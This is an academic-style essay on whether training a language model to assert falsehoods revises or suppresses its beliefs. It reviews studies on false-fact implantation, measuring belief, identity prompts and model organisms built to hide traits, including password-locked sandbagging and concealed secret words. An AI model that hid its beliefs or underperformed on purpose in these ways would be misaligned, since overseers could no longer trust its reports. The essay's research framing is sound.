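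By using the number 5, we also assume that the model prefers to assert what it believes. If the number were −5, the model would tend to assert the opposite, and a credence of 0.05 with no bonus would again give 4.5. We can rule this out by asking about other subjects, because such a model would also deny that Paris is the capital of France.

The next table gives the probability that each version of the model treats the sky as green.

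| Situation | Revision (b = 0.95, s = 0) | Suppression (b = 0.05, s = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Kite task, if the bonus covers only direct questions | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Kite task, if the bonus covers every task | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Direct question, after strong evidence that the sky is blue | 1.1% | 98.2% |

The kite task separates the two versions only if the bonus doesn't apply to it, but evidence can separate them even when the bonus covers every task. In the last row, the model receives evidence that is 361 times as likely if the sky is blue as if it is green. By Bayes's rule, this lowers the revised model's credence in "green" from 0.95 to 0.05, so it switches to "blue". The suppressing model already thought the sky was blue, and its bonus hasn't changed, so it keeps saying "green". The sky model in the earlier example repeated "green" when a user gave it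 measurements of skylight, which fits a bonus better than a high credence.

A more elaborate suppressing model could pass this test too. It would have to work out what a sincere believer in green would conclude from the evidence, and lower its bonus from 9 to about 0.5 to match. Let b* be that believer's credence. The model's log-odds would then always equal 5(2b* − 1), so its behavior would depend only on b* and not on its own credence b.

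Whether this model still differs from a revised one depends on what the network stores. In the version with a fixed bonus, a network might store b and s separately. If researchers raised the stored b from 0.05 to 0.95, the log-odds would go from 4.5 to 13.5. If they lowered it from 0.95 to 0.05 in the revised model, the log-odds would fall to −4.5. The two models would therefore be physically different. But a network might store only the total, 4.5. In that case "b = 0.05 and s = 9" would just be another way of writing 4.5, and Davidson's comparison with temperature scales would fit after all.

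An interpretationist can still prefer revision in this last case, because it predicts the same behavior without positing a hidden credence and a bonus that cancels it. A representationalist would also find no suppressed belief, since no state in the model represents the sky as blue. So even when suppression and revision predict exactly the same behavior, we have reason to favor revision, unless we treat simplicity as a convenience that isn't evidence of what the model believes.

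### A precedent from the study of consciousness

Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992), in *Time and the observer*, make a well-known argument that a similar question has no answer because there is no central place to look. They consider people who sincerely report seeing something that didn't happen. Suppose a woman without glasses walks past you, and a moment later you remember her wearing glasses. You may have seen her correctly, and your memory may have changed afterward. They call this explanation Orwellian, after the officials in George Orwell's *1984* who rewrite the records. Or your brain may have added the glasses before you were conscious of her. They call this explanation Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, which presented false evidence from the start.

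You would give the same report either way. To say which explanation is right, we would need to know whether the change came before or after you became conscious of seeing her. Dennett and Kinsbourne deny that this moment can be pinned down to a fraction of a second, because there is no such exact moment. The brain processes different features in different places at different times, and there is no "Cartesian Theater" where everything comes together for an inner audience. Without one, they argue, there is no real difference between the two explanations.

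Something similar could happen during a single run of the sky model. Suppose probes on a 40-layer network indicate "blue" up to layer 20 and "green" from layer 21 on. We could say that the model believes the sky is blue and its later layers conceal this, which resembles the Orwellian story. Or we could say that "blue" is only an early association, which the network replaces before it forms a belief, as in the Stalinesque story. If information doesn't become belief at any particular layer, these may be two descriptions of the same process.

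The analogy is weaker for the model's behavior as a whole. Dennett and Kinsbourne's two explanations predict the same reports from the subject at every point, while suppression and revision usually predict different behavior in indirect tasks. The effect of fine-tuning also lasts as long as the weights do, so researchers have time to run many tests. They can stop the network at layer 20, edit the "blue" state and see whether the model's cover story changes. Dennett and Kinsbourne's argument is about when something becomes conscious, so someone could accept it and still think there is a fact about what a person believes. Critics also dispute the original argument, claiming that the data on some visual illusions favor the Stalinesque explanation.

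### What could break a tie

Dennett thinks that whether indeterminacy is possible depends on what is inside the system. He contrasts his view with Fodor's, on which behavior is a noisy effect of a clean pattern of sentences stored in the brain. If Fodor were right, there would be a fact about whether Brown or Jones had come closer to the stored pattern. Dennett thinks that many small processes could produce behavior that looks orderly without any such pattern behind it.

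Language models are easier to check than brains, but researchers who find an internal state still have to work out what kind of state it is. Chalmers, quoted in DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, points out that a state representing a claim could be a belief, a goal, a degree of confidence or a supposition. In the toy model, researchers who found a state for "the sky is green" would still need to know whether it belonged to b or to s. They could vary the model's evidence and its instructions separately, much as philosophers separate belief from acceptance, and see which of them the state responded to.

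Some systems would have no internal state that could settle whether they hide a belief or have changed it. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary model that is an enormous table of stored replies. Some of its replies might look deceptive, but the table would contain nothing they had in common. A more realistic example is a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. It might find each one by searching through continuations, without any internal feature that represents discovered attacks. A network could similarly consistently deny that the sky is blue without any internal state that serves to hide a belief that it is. Smith and colleagues don't think the chess program's exact mechanism is very plausible for language models, and they note that any practical table of replies would be easy to expose.

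More behavioral evidence can also narrow the options, but only with an assumption about desires. Suppose researchers measure the log-odds on 20 tasks and allow each task its own bonus. They then have 20 measurements and 21 unknowns (the credence and the 20 bonuses), so every value of b fits the data. They might choose the interpretation with the fewest bonuses. If the model treats the sky as green in two direct questions and as blue in the other 18 tasks, suppression needs two bonuses for "green" and revision needs 18 for "blue". If the tasks were split ten and ten, each interpretation would need ten bonuses, and this rule would not favor either.

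Counting bonuses doesn't settle the question, because one rule can describe the 18 tasks just as one rule can describe the two. Someone who favors revision could say that the model believes the sky is green but keeps its old habits when nobody asks about the sky directly. This interpretation predicts different behavior on unfamiliar tasks. Habits should cover tasks that resemble the original training text, while a belief should also guide the model when it needs the sky's color for something new, such as choosing a filter for an invented camera. If the model consistently treats the sky as blue in such tasks, the habit explanation becomes much less plausible. If its answers to them are also split, with no pattern that favors either interpretation, its case begins to look like Ella's.

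According to Curry, Dennett thought radically different but equally good interpretations mattered for metaphysics but were negligible in practice. Dennett was mostly thinking of people, whose needs are stable and familiar. His confidence may not carry over to language models, since we know so little about what they want. How often such interpretations arise depends partly on whether a single belief can predict what a model does across many tasks. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) investigates this by fitting one hidden value to a model's answers to many different prompts.

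## Does a single belief predict what a model says and does?

If a model has a belief about something, a few of its answers on the subject should predict others. Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a machine learning researcher, tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models many questions that depended on the same uncertain fact, inferred a single number from some of the answers, and checked how well it predicted the rest. They interpret the number as the model's degree of belief. An interpretationist would count good predictions as evidence that the model has beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder don't commit to that view.

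### One number for sixteen answers

In one of their tasks, the model reads a short profile of a patient and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the patient has it. When the model states a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that its statements scatter around z, with z as their average. For a yes-or-no decision, numbered j, they assume that

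log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ log(z / (1 − z)), with βⱼ > 0.

αⱼ is the model's general inclination to say yes to that question, and βⱼ is how strongly its answer depends on z. If the question is whether to test the patient, and α is 2.77 and β is 2, the model recommends the test 16 percent of the time when z is 0.1, half the time when z is 0.2, and 75 percent of the time when z is 0.3. It behaves roughly as if its cutoff were 20 percent. Requiring β to be positive means that a stronger belief in the disease always makes the test more likely. Without restrictions like this, one number could encode any set of answers, so a good fit would not be evidence of a single belief.

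Smolin and Wilder asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 patients. Three ask how likely the disease is, and the model answers with a number, a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely", or one of five ranges. The other thirteen ask for a decision. One of these gives no guidance, and the rest state a rule in one of three ways. For example, the prompt may tell the model to test anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20 percent, state that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as testing a healthy one, or offer a bet that wins four points if the patient is sick and loses one if not. All three lead to the same choice for someone who only wants the best expected result. If r replaces four, the cutoff is 1/(r + 1), and Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19.

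They repeated all this for 500 situations from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and for 500 forecasts of social science experiments. This design partly avoids the problem that we don't know models' goals, because the prompts define a good outcome. A model may not fully adopt the goals in the prompt, but a consistent departure from them shows up in α.

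The researchers fitted the equations on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. They inferred z from the three probability questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. Their main score was concordance, the chance that the prediction puts two cases in the right order. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate even for a way of framing decisions, or a whole domain, that the fit had not included.

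Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each model with two hidden numbers instead of one. The predictions hardly changed across all 27 combinations of nine models and three domains. This matters for the sky model, because describing a model that reports one belief and acts on another should take two numbers. As another check for hidden knowledge, they tested whether decisions contained information about the right answer that z did not. They found very little such information in highly capable models.

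Less capable models did much worse. Many also changed their probability cutoff when the wording changed, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still draw on one degree of belief, even if it doesn't hold that belief as a probability. So a model that gives an event a 60 percent chance and then declines a favorable bet on it isn't necessarily hiding anything.

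In the best models, the probability a model gave when asked captured over 90 percent of the predictive power of z. That is encouraging for finding out what a model believes, but none of these models had been trained to misreport. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts tell the model to reason in writing before it answers, so the belief they measure may partly come from that reasoning. To test this, they had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then sampled five probability estimates from each passage. The choice of passage typically explained about half the variation in the estimates. If the weights and the case alone fixed the belief, estimates that followed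 the same passage would differ as much as estimates that followed different ones.

They then sampled twenty passages per case and asked all sixteen questions after each. An answer generally predicted other answers after the same passage better than it predicted answers after a different one, though it usually predicted both to some extent. So the weights and the conversation each determine part of the belief, which gives some support to Beckmann and Butlin's idea that each conversation has its own believer. Two conversations with the sky model could therefore yield different beliefs simply because the model reasoned differently in each.

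### Statements and actions that shift separately

Smolin and Wilder asked about one situation at a time. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how models' positions change over a long session. They compared models' stated positions on moral, safety and political questions with the positions implied by their actions, before and after the models debated or faced persuasion from another model, read long texts or did online research. The table gives some of the results as the percentage of positions that changed.

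| Model and activity | Stated position changed | Position implied by actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's and Claude 4 Sonnet's stated positions shifted within the first few rounds when another model tried to persuade them, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

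A single belief could produce these differences in how much and how quickly the models' statements and actions changed. Suppose a model's belief that a policy is right falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If it endorses the policy only above 0.5 but acts on it above 0.3, its answer to a direct question will reverse while its action stays the same. If the belief falls to 0.2 much later, the action will change too. Another finding by Geng and colleagues is harder to explain with a single belief. The choice of persuasion technique affected stated positions but had no detectable effect on actions, whereas a technique that moves the underlying belief further should usually move both. However, this comparison involved only two models, and an effect on actions may have been too small to detect. Geng and colleagues also note that neither measure has to match a model's internal belief.

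A model can also contradict itself within a single decision. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the model gpt-oss-20b to move through a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and tried to move that way anyway.

They measured such failures by reading the model's belief about its position from its activations and inferring from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given that belief, minus the expected value of the move the model made. This gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. These sizes are uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29 percent of unfamiliar moves before reasoning and 45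 percent after it, while guessing among the four directions would get 25 percent.

This model reported a wall and then walked into it, even though nobody had trained it to conceal anything. So if the sky model says "green" and orders blue paint, the conflict alone is weak evidence of concealment. Researchers also need to know how often the model contradicts itself about facts that nobody has altered.

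### Equal answers that respond differently to evidence

Two people can agree that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads when one has seen two tosses and the other forty. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. An observer who starts out thinking every bias equally likely, and sees k heads in n tosses, should predict heads with probability

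p = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a predicted probability of heads of 0.5. If the next toss is heads, the first prediction rises to 0.6 and the second only to 0.51.

To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave models evidence about a coin, followed by m new tosses, and fitted the resulting estimates to

estimate = c + aπ + Sκ,

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ is the share in the new. The weight is m × a / S. For the ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64, as it should be.

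The models weighed the same evidence differently depending on its form. Li and colleagues showed each model 64 coin tosses in two forms, a list and a summary giving the number of heads and tails. They selected cases in which the two forms led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In the fifth, it moved 2.5 times as far after the list, and the sixth treated the two forms alike. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the models treated 64 tosses as if there were between 20 and 53 when they were listed, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

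Li and colleagues also edited activations so that a model gave the estimate it would have given after seeing more heads. In two smaller models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the edit's effect, while an irrelevant passage of the same length left it in place. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, retained the edited estimate about as well as one based on real tosses. They suggest that models generally store an answer without the evidence for it, and have to work out the evidence again from the text in their context.

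A single degree of belief cannot predict this. Two states with the same z may give the same answers to all sixteen of Smolin and Wilder's questions but react differently to new information. Their test with two hidden numbers could not have revealed this, because none of the questions added evidence. Differences in prompts and models make the two studies easier to reconcile. Li and colleagues mostly asked for answers without written reasoning. When three of their models reasoned first, they wrote down the counts, and 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67 in either form. Smolin and Wilder always asked for reasoning, and their strongest results came from more capable models. Li and colleagues say that their smaller models have at best one degree of belief for each way of asking.

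### When a model is told that it is another model

A prompt can also make a model say something false about itself, and it may then be unclear whether the model believes it. Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba. They compared this with prompts from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. In one of these, the model plays a Secret Service agent whom the president questions about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing a novel, describing how the agent snaps to attention.

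The researchers tried to end the performance by writing, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" Gemini almost always identified itself as Google's model again after MASK prompts, but rarely did after the Qwen prompts. Getting it to do so then took long questioning with convincing evidence, or contrived prompts like those used to get around a model's safety rules.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. They think the Qwen prompts had a different effect from the MASK prompts because they were more plausible. When asked whether they would be likely to meet each prompt in real use, all four models tested rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible. Smith and colleagues also could not easily make Gemini act as though it were Qwen without a system prompt.

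The rival explanation is that Gemini was following instructions, since its developers train it to obey a system prompt throughout a conversation. Smith and colleagues reject this because neither the prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" nor prompts to play obviously fictional or implausible characters had the same effect. They reason that if Gemini were simply obeying, it should have kept up those roles too.

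However, I would expect an obedient model to do what Gemini did. Asking a model to stop role-playing can cancel an instruction to pretend, but not a plain statement that it is an assistant from another company. One of the four prompt templates says how the model would explain its background if a user asked. The evidence that brought Gemini back doesn't decide the matter either, because both a person who has changed their mind and an employee who learns that a rule no longer applies respond to evidence.

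A better test would use tasks that depend on the model's identity without asking about it. If Gemini believes it is Qwen, it should consult Qwen's documentation to find out how much text it can take in, and accept a bet that Alibaba built it. If it only has an instruction to introduce itself as Qwen, it should do neither when it has a good reason to get the answer right.

### A proposal for testing a model before and after fine-tuning

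None of these experiments used a model trained to assert a falsehood. Smolin and Wilder studied released models, Geng and Smith and their colleagues changed the text in the context window, and Li and colleagues changed either the text or the activations. Other researchers have studied models fine-tuned on false claims, but Smolin and Wilder's method could add a measure of whether one belief still accounts for such a model's answers. What follows is only a proposal.

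A single claim, such as one about the sky's color, can't show whether the training raised z or α. Researchers could instead choose 500 claims that the model holds with varying confidence and fine-tune it to assert 50 false ones, including "the sky is green", without training it on the other 450.

Before the training, the researchers would ask the model all sixteen questions about every claim and fit α and β for each decision. Afterward they would ask the same questions again, keeping the old α and β. If the old values no longer predicted the answers about the 450 untouched claims, the training would have changed how the model answers in general, and the researchers would have to refit α and β on those claims. Then, for each trained claim, they would infer z once from the three probability questions and once from the thirteen decisions.

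The probability questions should not mention any decision, in case the stakes influence the answer. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has a useful template. Its belief prompt gives only the evidence and the event, in a separate context, and the researchers average five replies. They build equivalent decisions from one cutoff probability. At a cutoff of 20 percent, for example, the model can pay 100 to avoid a loss of 500, or stake 100 to win 400.

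The next table shows what each state would predict for a trained claim that the model gave a probability of 0.05 before training. The numbers are illustrative.

| State after training | z from probability questions | z from decisions | Does one number fit all the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief revision | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Suppression in statements only | 0.95 | 0.05 | No, but two numbers would |
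| Suppression in every task | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Low confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| In-between belief | Varies with the question | Varies with the question | No |

With α at 2.77 and β at 2, a model that had revised its belief would accept a four-to-one bet on a green sky almost every time. A model that only hid its original belief in what it said would accept about 4 percent of the time. A model in between might accept bets on a green sky but choose paint for a blue sky.

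To call a state mixed, researchers would need to show that a single number fits the trained claims worse after fine-tuning than before, while still fitting the untouched claims well. They should therefore use a model capable enough for a single number to fit well before fine-tuning. They should also repeat the branching test before and after, since written reasoning produces a good deal of variation even without fine-tuning.

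The table can't separate belief revision from suppression in every task. To tell them apart, the researchers could add contrary evidence, as in the earlier toy model, and check whether the model's confidence shifts as much on trained claims as on untouched claims it held with similar confidence. Li and colleagues suggest a related experiment that nobody had run when they wrote. They would fine-tune one model on examples that resemble evidence and another directly on the target probability, then see whether contrary evidence changes both models at the same rate.

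The training procedure could also affect the outcome. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), the same group found that a reward that ignores part of a model's information does not determine what happens to that part. Its survival depends partly on whether training also keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. The language model experiments used small models and artificial data, so the size of the effect in ordinary fine-tuning is unknown. It would be worth training the sky model with and without such a constraint.

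The claim about the sky's color may be one of the less informative in the set. A model is probably almost certain of the color before the training, and cutoffs between 5 and 33 percent can't distinguish a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. Smaller changes would be detectable for claims the model moderately doubts at the start.

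## How far trained-in claims reach beyond the trained answers

If fine-tuning has changed what the sky model believes, "green" should also appear in its answers on tasks that weren't scored in training. Researchers have tested this with other false claims, mostly because they want a reliable way to change a model's beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They then measured "belief depth", their term for how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the model's original training.

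They sorted the claims into four classes by plausibility:

- Egregious claims contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.
- Subtle claims are technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Some claims concern events shortly before the model's training data ends, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
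- Others concern events after that point, such as that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.

For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, because a false claim on its own leaves too much open. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, doesn't settle whether a year still lasts 365 days. Similarly, rewarding a model only for answering "green" when asked the color of the sky leaves unexplained what happened to the scattering of blue light.

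Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim. For the first, they had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, which rewrites particular associations in the weights, for instance changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated texts that take the claim for granted. They used 40,000 texts per claim, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim everywhere.

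### Which claims took hold

The first measure is generality, or whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each response fit the false temperature or the true one. Prompting and document training both spread the claims into related tasks, although the egregious claims did poorly in practical ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

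For events after the end of the training data, the model already leaned toward the false versions before fine-tuning, because the researchers had picked surprising real events and then denied them. A high score on these events is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning did anything. The researchers also discarded responses that the judge found ambiguous. This makes sense for comparing methods, but a model with an in-between belief might produce many ambiguous responses, and the scores exclude them.

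The second measure is robustness. The researchers told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had received the claim in a prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregiously false, and some tried to persuade the other model by citing details from the invented world. Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting does not change a model's underlying belief.

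That conclusion is probably right for claims like the gravity law, but the collapse of a belief under pressure doesn't prove it. Someone who has read one article about Roman concrete may believe its claim, and should still drop it on hearing that the article was a hoax. Li and colleagues' coin experiments showed that two equally confident predictions can rest on different amounts of evidence, so a belief that comes from a single prompt could be real but rest on little evidence. The document-trained models' resistance to counterevidence is an odd sign of sincere belief, since a sincere believer should hesitate when the counterevidence is good. It counts as a sign of belief only because the model's other knowledge is also hard to shift.

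Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and had it produce up to about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) of critical reasoning. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the claims, and the model switched sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. The researchers note that current training may not teach models to question their assumptions.

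The third measure compares internal representations. A standard truth probe, fitted on ordinary true and false statements, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. This held after both prompting and document training, and again the egregious claims did worst. In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted probes specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained claims about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about events shortly before it.

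Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim. The generated documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and a probe might detect traces of that.

The more plausible claims trained in through documents are the best examples of belief revision in this literature. A model that uses 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes in a recipe, a budget and an argument, and whose internal states represent 450 as true and 350 as false, meets most of the criteria for belief that a representationalist or a dispositionalist would set. Claims about events after the training data differ slightly, because the model had no earlier belief about them to revise.

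The gravity model fits neither label. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find what was wrong with a text asserting it. If it had been hiding a belief in Newton's law, it had no evident reason to hide it from a student with a physics problem and then reveal it to someone who wanted a text corrected. If it had changed its belief, it should have missed the error. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case. The model uses the false law when it needs a law of gravity and rejects it when the law's truth is the topic. The invented sky model does the reverse, giving the false answer when the sky's color is the topic and relying on the true one elsewhere.

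The researchers measured how plausible each claim was to the original model by the probability it gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most of their measures, this accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in results between claims. The claim that the sky is green would start from a very low probability, so even extensive training on documents asserting it would probably leave a model more like the gravity model than the cake model.

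### What belief depth takes for granted

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted claim resembles knowledge from the model's original training, which is taken as the standard case of belief. This avoids the question of what a belief is. The measure assumes that the original knowledge has a consistent profile, which is reasonable for the capital of France but less so for subjects on which models contradict themselves without any special training.

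The measure also combines criteria from rival theories. Generality and robustness are patterns of behavior, while the probe results concern internal states. When all three agree, a dispositionalist and a representationalist reach the same verdict. But Slocum and colleagues have no formula for combining measures that disagree, and the word "depth" suggests a single scale where there may be several. The prompted models did well on generality and the standard probe but badly under challenge. Slocum and colleagues say such a model "knows" that the claim is false. Someone who thinks belief is relative to a context could say instead that the prompt created a belief in that conversation and the challenge removed it. The scores would be the same in either case, so a score between the extremes can't show whether there is a hidden fact about what the model believes, whether belief is a matter of degree,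 or whether there is no fact.

A model that consistently pretended to believe a claim would also score high. The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current metrics can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is pretending to. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on open questions and multiple choice, but much worse when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. The document-trained models held up under that scrutiny, so they weren't pretending in the way the instructed model was. The check can't rule out a pretense that would continue even after an explicit request to stop.

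Measures of belief also become less useful when someone trains on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to act on any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They define belief by behavior, and count the model as believing a claim if it acts on the claim without mentioning that the prompt supplied it. On simple questions about claims not used in training, the model did this 9 percent of the time before training and 86 percent after training on documents about 10,000 other claims. They then added a reward for not citing the prompt, and the scores mostly rose further. But they acknowledge that this reward targeted what they were measuring, so a higher score might no longer reflect a deeper belief.

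### What the training has to contain

Document training produces broad changes largely because the documents vary. Slocum and colleagues replaced 40,000 varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of a single description. Models trained on the paraphrases answered direct questions about as well, but were much worse at applying the claim in indirect tasks. The data used in assertion fine-tuning usually resembles the paraphrases. A model trained on a thousand rewordings of "What color is the sky?" will probably answer "green" very reliably but still treat the sky as blue in indirect tasks, such as choosing a kite.

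Claims can still take hold through training in a question-and-answer format, though. The researchers also implanted claims with generated conversations, in which the assistant gave baking advice, drew up reading lists and so on. When they trained on both sides of each conversation, the claims took hold about as well as they did with documents. Training only on the assistant's side, the usual practice, worked less well.

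Telling the model that the texts were false seemed to matter little. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, but this weakened the training's effect only for the egregious claims. They also trained the model on conversations whose system prompt said the claims were false and told it to pretend otherwise. In that case, the model stopped asserting the claims once they removed the prompt. They suggest that the model learned to assert the claims as a kind of role-play, without changing its normal beliefs.

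This explanation is a guess about the network's workings, but it suggests that what the sky model learns could depend on whether its training prompts asked it to play a part. Two trainers might use the same "green" answers, with only one of them including such a request. That trainer's model might say "green" only when someone sets up the role again, while the other's might say it to everybody. This fits Marks and colleagues' account of training, since lines spoken in a role are poor evidence of what the speaker believes.

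Training on documents can also fail to change how a model acts when the claims are less clear-cut than a baking temperature. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared two kinds of training. Models trained on conversations in which the speaker expressed liberal or conservative views shifted less on questions further from politics, but their behavior still changed on a task that measured gender bias. Models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis changed their attitude when asked directly about the subject, but behaved as before on practical tasks and on loosely related questions.

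By contrast, the document-trained models in Slocum and colleagues' study did use their claims in practical tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that the cake claim determines the right answer whenever a task involves an oven, whereas a claim about factory farming changes a recommendation only if the model also cares about animals or assumes that the user does. So when a trained claim doesn't affect what a model does, we can fairly infer suppression or a reflex only if the claim alone would settle what to do, as it would in the kite and paint tasks.

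### Training on reactions instead of claims

Training can also work in the other direction, from the consequences of a belief to the belief itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) began with the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's passing thoughts, ways of coping, what they notice and how they explain events. They trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on short first-person reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They wrote a separate set of about 343 reactions for each of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Words that name the belief occurred in at most 1.2 percent of the replies.

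Wu and colleagues tested the models on 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply with the highest average probability as the model's choice. They focused on five kinds of question that the training had not covered, including statements about oneself, coping and explanations of events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Afterward they chose the trained belief between 31 and 41 percent of the time. Training on neutral replies to the same events did not have this effect.

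The belief also changed how the models used their knowledge. When the researchers offered "I don't know" as an option on factual questions, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable chose it far more often than models trained on the opposite belief, and 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both kinds of model could answer correctly. Without that option, both kinds got about as many questions right.

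An "incapable" model that says it doesn't know the answer is therefore making a false statement about itself. It retains the fact and fails to report it, which looks like suppression. A better explanation is that it underestimates its own ability, since its training gave it no reason to hide facts. If so, the statement is a mistake, not a lie. A trained belief about one subject, here the model's own ability, can thus look like concealment on another.

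It is less clear whether training revised the models' beliefs about themselves. Before training, no belief dominated their choices, and in six of the ten models the most common choice changed with the system prompt, so there was little to revise. After training, the models still chose a reply other than the one matching the trained claim more than half the time. The shift also fell to 44 to 88 percent of its size when the researchers dropped the training setting, in which the model was an ordinary person talking to a counselor.

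Two further findings count against treating the result as a belief about the self. The models changed their judgments of Jordan, a stranger who did not appear in the training, about as much as their judgments of themselves. And when Wu and colleagues corrected one model's choices for how much it liked each reply regardless of the situation, the shift fell from 22 points to 6.1, and the remainder no longer favored the trained belief in particular. That model may have learned to prefer a certain kind of reply as much as it acquired an opinion. Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses that behaves as Beck's theory predicts, and they did not test how the models respond to contrary evidence. On their evidence, the state is partial, broad and somewhat dependent on role, so "in-between" describes it better than "revised".

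### Models trained to hide a belief

Researchers have also tried to build suppression deliberately, in models called model organisms. These are trained to have a known hidden trait so that others can test methods of finding it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding.

In three of the families, the builders had checked only that the models behaved as intended. These include models that underperform unless the prompt contains a password. One team said that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming. In three others, the builders had some evidence of a belief but couldn't exclude a conditioned reflex. In one of these, the models give hints about a secret word that never appears in their training data.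 That suggests they have worked out the word, but they could also have learned which hints to give without representing it. The evidence is strongest for models trained to treat their user as a man or a woman and to deny knowing which.

Confessions are an unreliable guide to these models because many of them are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes confesses to traits it was never trained to have. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version about four such hidden traits, including inventing citations, it admitted to them on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. A fine-tuned Llama's confession may therefore not be a result of its fine-tuning.

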